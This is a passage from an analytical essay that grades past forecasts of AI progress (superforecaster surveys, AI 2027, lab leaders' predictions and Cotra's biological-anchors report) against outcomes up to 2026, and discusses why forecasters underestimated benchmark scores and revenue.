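| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most of the expert panel's forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% (higher than most) | 94% by September |
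| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever company leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months. The leaders' specific dates have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three forecasts that failed in 2025: Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. Of the five forecasts settled in the ledger by September 2026, only one, an olympiad gold medal, came true. However, the ledger is a deliberate collection of the loudest predictions, which are more likely to fail than the average forecast.

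Amodei's forecast was wrong about programming in general but only slightly early for Anthropic itself. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Musk's forecast was wrong by a much larger and still unknown amount. Todd's rule works for claims like Amodei's but has not been much use for claims like Musk's.

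Two later forecasts were still unresolved. In January 2026 Amodei thought the industry was six to 12 months from AI doing most software engineering from start to finish. In October, OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, which suggests that his forecast was also too early. Anthropic had predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting that prediction as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI still obviously cannot automate AI research or do other work on that scale. Its author expected the prediction to fail.

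Counting correct predictions can mislead when forecasters give no probabilities. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions for the following year, 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That record could reflect great skill or very little, depending on how bold the predictions were.

### How AI 2027 has scored

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts of rapid progress because it gave numbers for specific dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each measure had moved with the scenario's pace. Progress that took 20 months instead of the predicted ten, for example, counted as 50%. They estimated the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

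In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI begins to take over AI research 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65% of that speed, it would take 32 months (21/0.65) to reach that point, in December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it further, to mid-2028.

That overall figure depends on how they averaged. They gave each category of prediction equal weight, whereas a simple average of the 15 predictions would have been 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown roughly on schedule. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the forecast of 85%.

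In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, so the increase does not by itself show that progress had sped up. Its largest numerical error was about public concern, which had not risen in the survey it used. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but as far as the group could tell, this had not happened. The group grades its own work, but it publishes its calculations and has reported many misses.

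Lifland's experience shows how quickly such a verdict can change. When the group wrote *AI 2027*, its model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unnoticed mistakes. In August 2026 he was glad he had, but by November he and his colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

### Why the biological-anchors forecast ran late

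Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was the most influential AI timeline forecast of its day. It estimated how many calculations it would take to train transformative AI, and when a developer could afford them. Nobody knew the number required, so Cotra combined several guesses based on biology. One started from the computing power of the human brain, and another from all the calculations in all animal brains during evolution, about 10⁴⁵. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³. The report's forecast for the arrival of transformative AI centred on the 2050s.

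Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He thinks Cotra was right that more computing power would drive progress, and close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. The main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Cotra's figure amounted to an improvement of about 30% a year, while the estimate from later data was about 200%.

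Small differences in yearly growth greatly affect how long a large increase in effective compute takes. Suppose AI needs a 10¹²-fold increase, roughly the scale Alexander uses. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, this takes 12/log₁₀(g) years. In the model, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, with growth in computing power itself contributing a factor of about 2.8.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Time to cross the gap |
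|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 3.6× | 22 years |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13 years |
| Computing power corrected as well | 10.7× | 12 years |

Correcting all the numbers moves the forecast ten years earlier, and one of them accounts for nine of those years. Cotra's full model was more complicated than this, but when John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of it, the median also moved earlier, from 2043 to 2030.

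Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her forecast. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work on it directly. By 2020, matching the 2012 network was an easy task, and later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the ways to save computing power.

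The report was also overconfident. In an early critique, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that it used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress, where it should have used ranges. Partly as a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. A range of 30% to 200% a year would have covered both the 22-year and 13-year crossings in the table.

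One reader in the discussion on Astral Codex Ten suspected another cause, social pressure to give a respectable date. The reader suggested that if a better figure for algorithmic progress had produced a startling date, Cotra might have adjusted something else. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study then available. The reader answered that Cotra later moved her date earlier by changing other parts of the model, so she had more freedom than Alexander suggested. Neither could settle the matter, because it is hard to infer a forecaster's motives from a spreadsheet.

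The post-mortem is limited because transformative AI had not arrived, so Alexander judged the model against what people expected in 2026. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, Cotra's original date will have been closer than 2030. But Alexander does show that one of the model's inputs was badly wrong. Better measurements of how fast methods were improving would have corrected it, without any explanation of how a trained network works.

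### Unforecastable, or merely underestimated?

General forecasters have mostly underestimated AI test scores, both in the contests described above and in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, where Open Philanthropy found the same pattern. If progress were simply unpredictable, their forecasts would have been too high about as often as too low. Critics of numerical forecasts could cite this record as proof that nobody can predict AI, but forecasters can correct errors that keep going in the same direction.

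Some people also forecast much better than others using the same public information. The AI Digest's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Months later, with more evidence, most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected less than Todd's 32% by the end of 2026. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress, but by less than most other forecasts underestimated it.

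Besides expecting progress to fall back towards its pre-2024 rate, Todd mistakenly projected low scores linearly rather than exponentially, and many others probably did too. Early on, linear and exponential growth can look much the same. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who expects two more points every six months will forecast 10% after another year and a half, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will forecast 32%.

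Extending past trends would not have prevented every miss. The paper that introduced the MATH benchmark extrapolated from the very slow rise in scores as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would take better methods. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey extrapolated revenue growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. Before 2026, AI had no record of solving famous open problems, so forecasters had no trend to extend.

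The tournament's finding that forecasters could not beat a trend rule is also weak evidence that the rule would have predicted the AI results. The finding covers all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a simple rule does well on both.

Forecasters gave too little weight to trends they could see, which explains much of their error on test scores but much less of their error on things AI had never done. For those, they could at most have inferred from the trend that a surprise was becoming more likely.

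### Test scores and effects on the world

Epoch AI concluded from the 2025 survey that people had forecast test scores well and real-world effects less well, perhaps because they had less data on the effects. The difference looks larger than it is because a test score cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far off a forecast can be, while effects such as revenue have no upper limit.

The revenue question also started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. The three companies' combined revenue rate at the end of 2024 was probably about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the higher starting point. That is still more than a quarter below the true figure, but much closer than the median forecast of $16 billion.

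Other effects were no larger than people expected. Respondents expected three times as much public concern about technology as polls later showed. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. A forecaster who had raised every estimate to correct for past caution would have done better on revenue but worse on these effects.

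Test scores have sometimes been hard to forecast too. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them. A forecast of 14% was therefore off by about three problems, too small a difference to infer much about the general pace of progress.

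### How much a few years can show

Almost all these outcomes date from 2021 or later, and most of them have the same cause. If eight forecasts were unrelated and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all eight being too low would be 1 in 256. That chance would rise to 1 in 2 if all eight results depended on the same advances in language models, so that the forecasts were either all too high or all too low. The true figure is somewhere in between, so a run of underestimates is a reason to expect somewhat faster progress than forecast, but it is far from proof that forecasts for the next decade will also be too low.

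Short-range accuracy has also been little help in judging whose long-range forecasts are right. In the tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later. Some people with long timelines expect test scores to rise quickly but consider high scores weak evidence of general ability, so a few years of rapid gains need not change their minds.

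Superforecasters earned their name on much shorter-term questions. The original tournaments ranked forecasters after seasons of about nine months with over 100 questions each (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). Long-range forecasts are rarely tested this way, and people may treat them differently. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people look harder for evidence on their own side when there is little risk of being proved embarrassingly wrong.

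The next batch of answers from the tournament is due in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally would give the experts 90% of the weight. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' weight would rise only from 50% to 52%.
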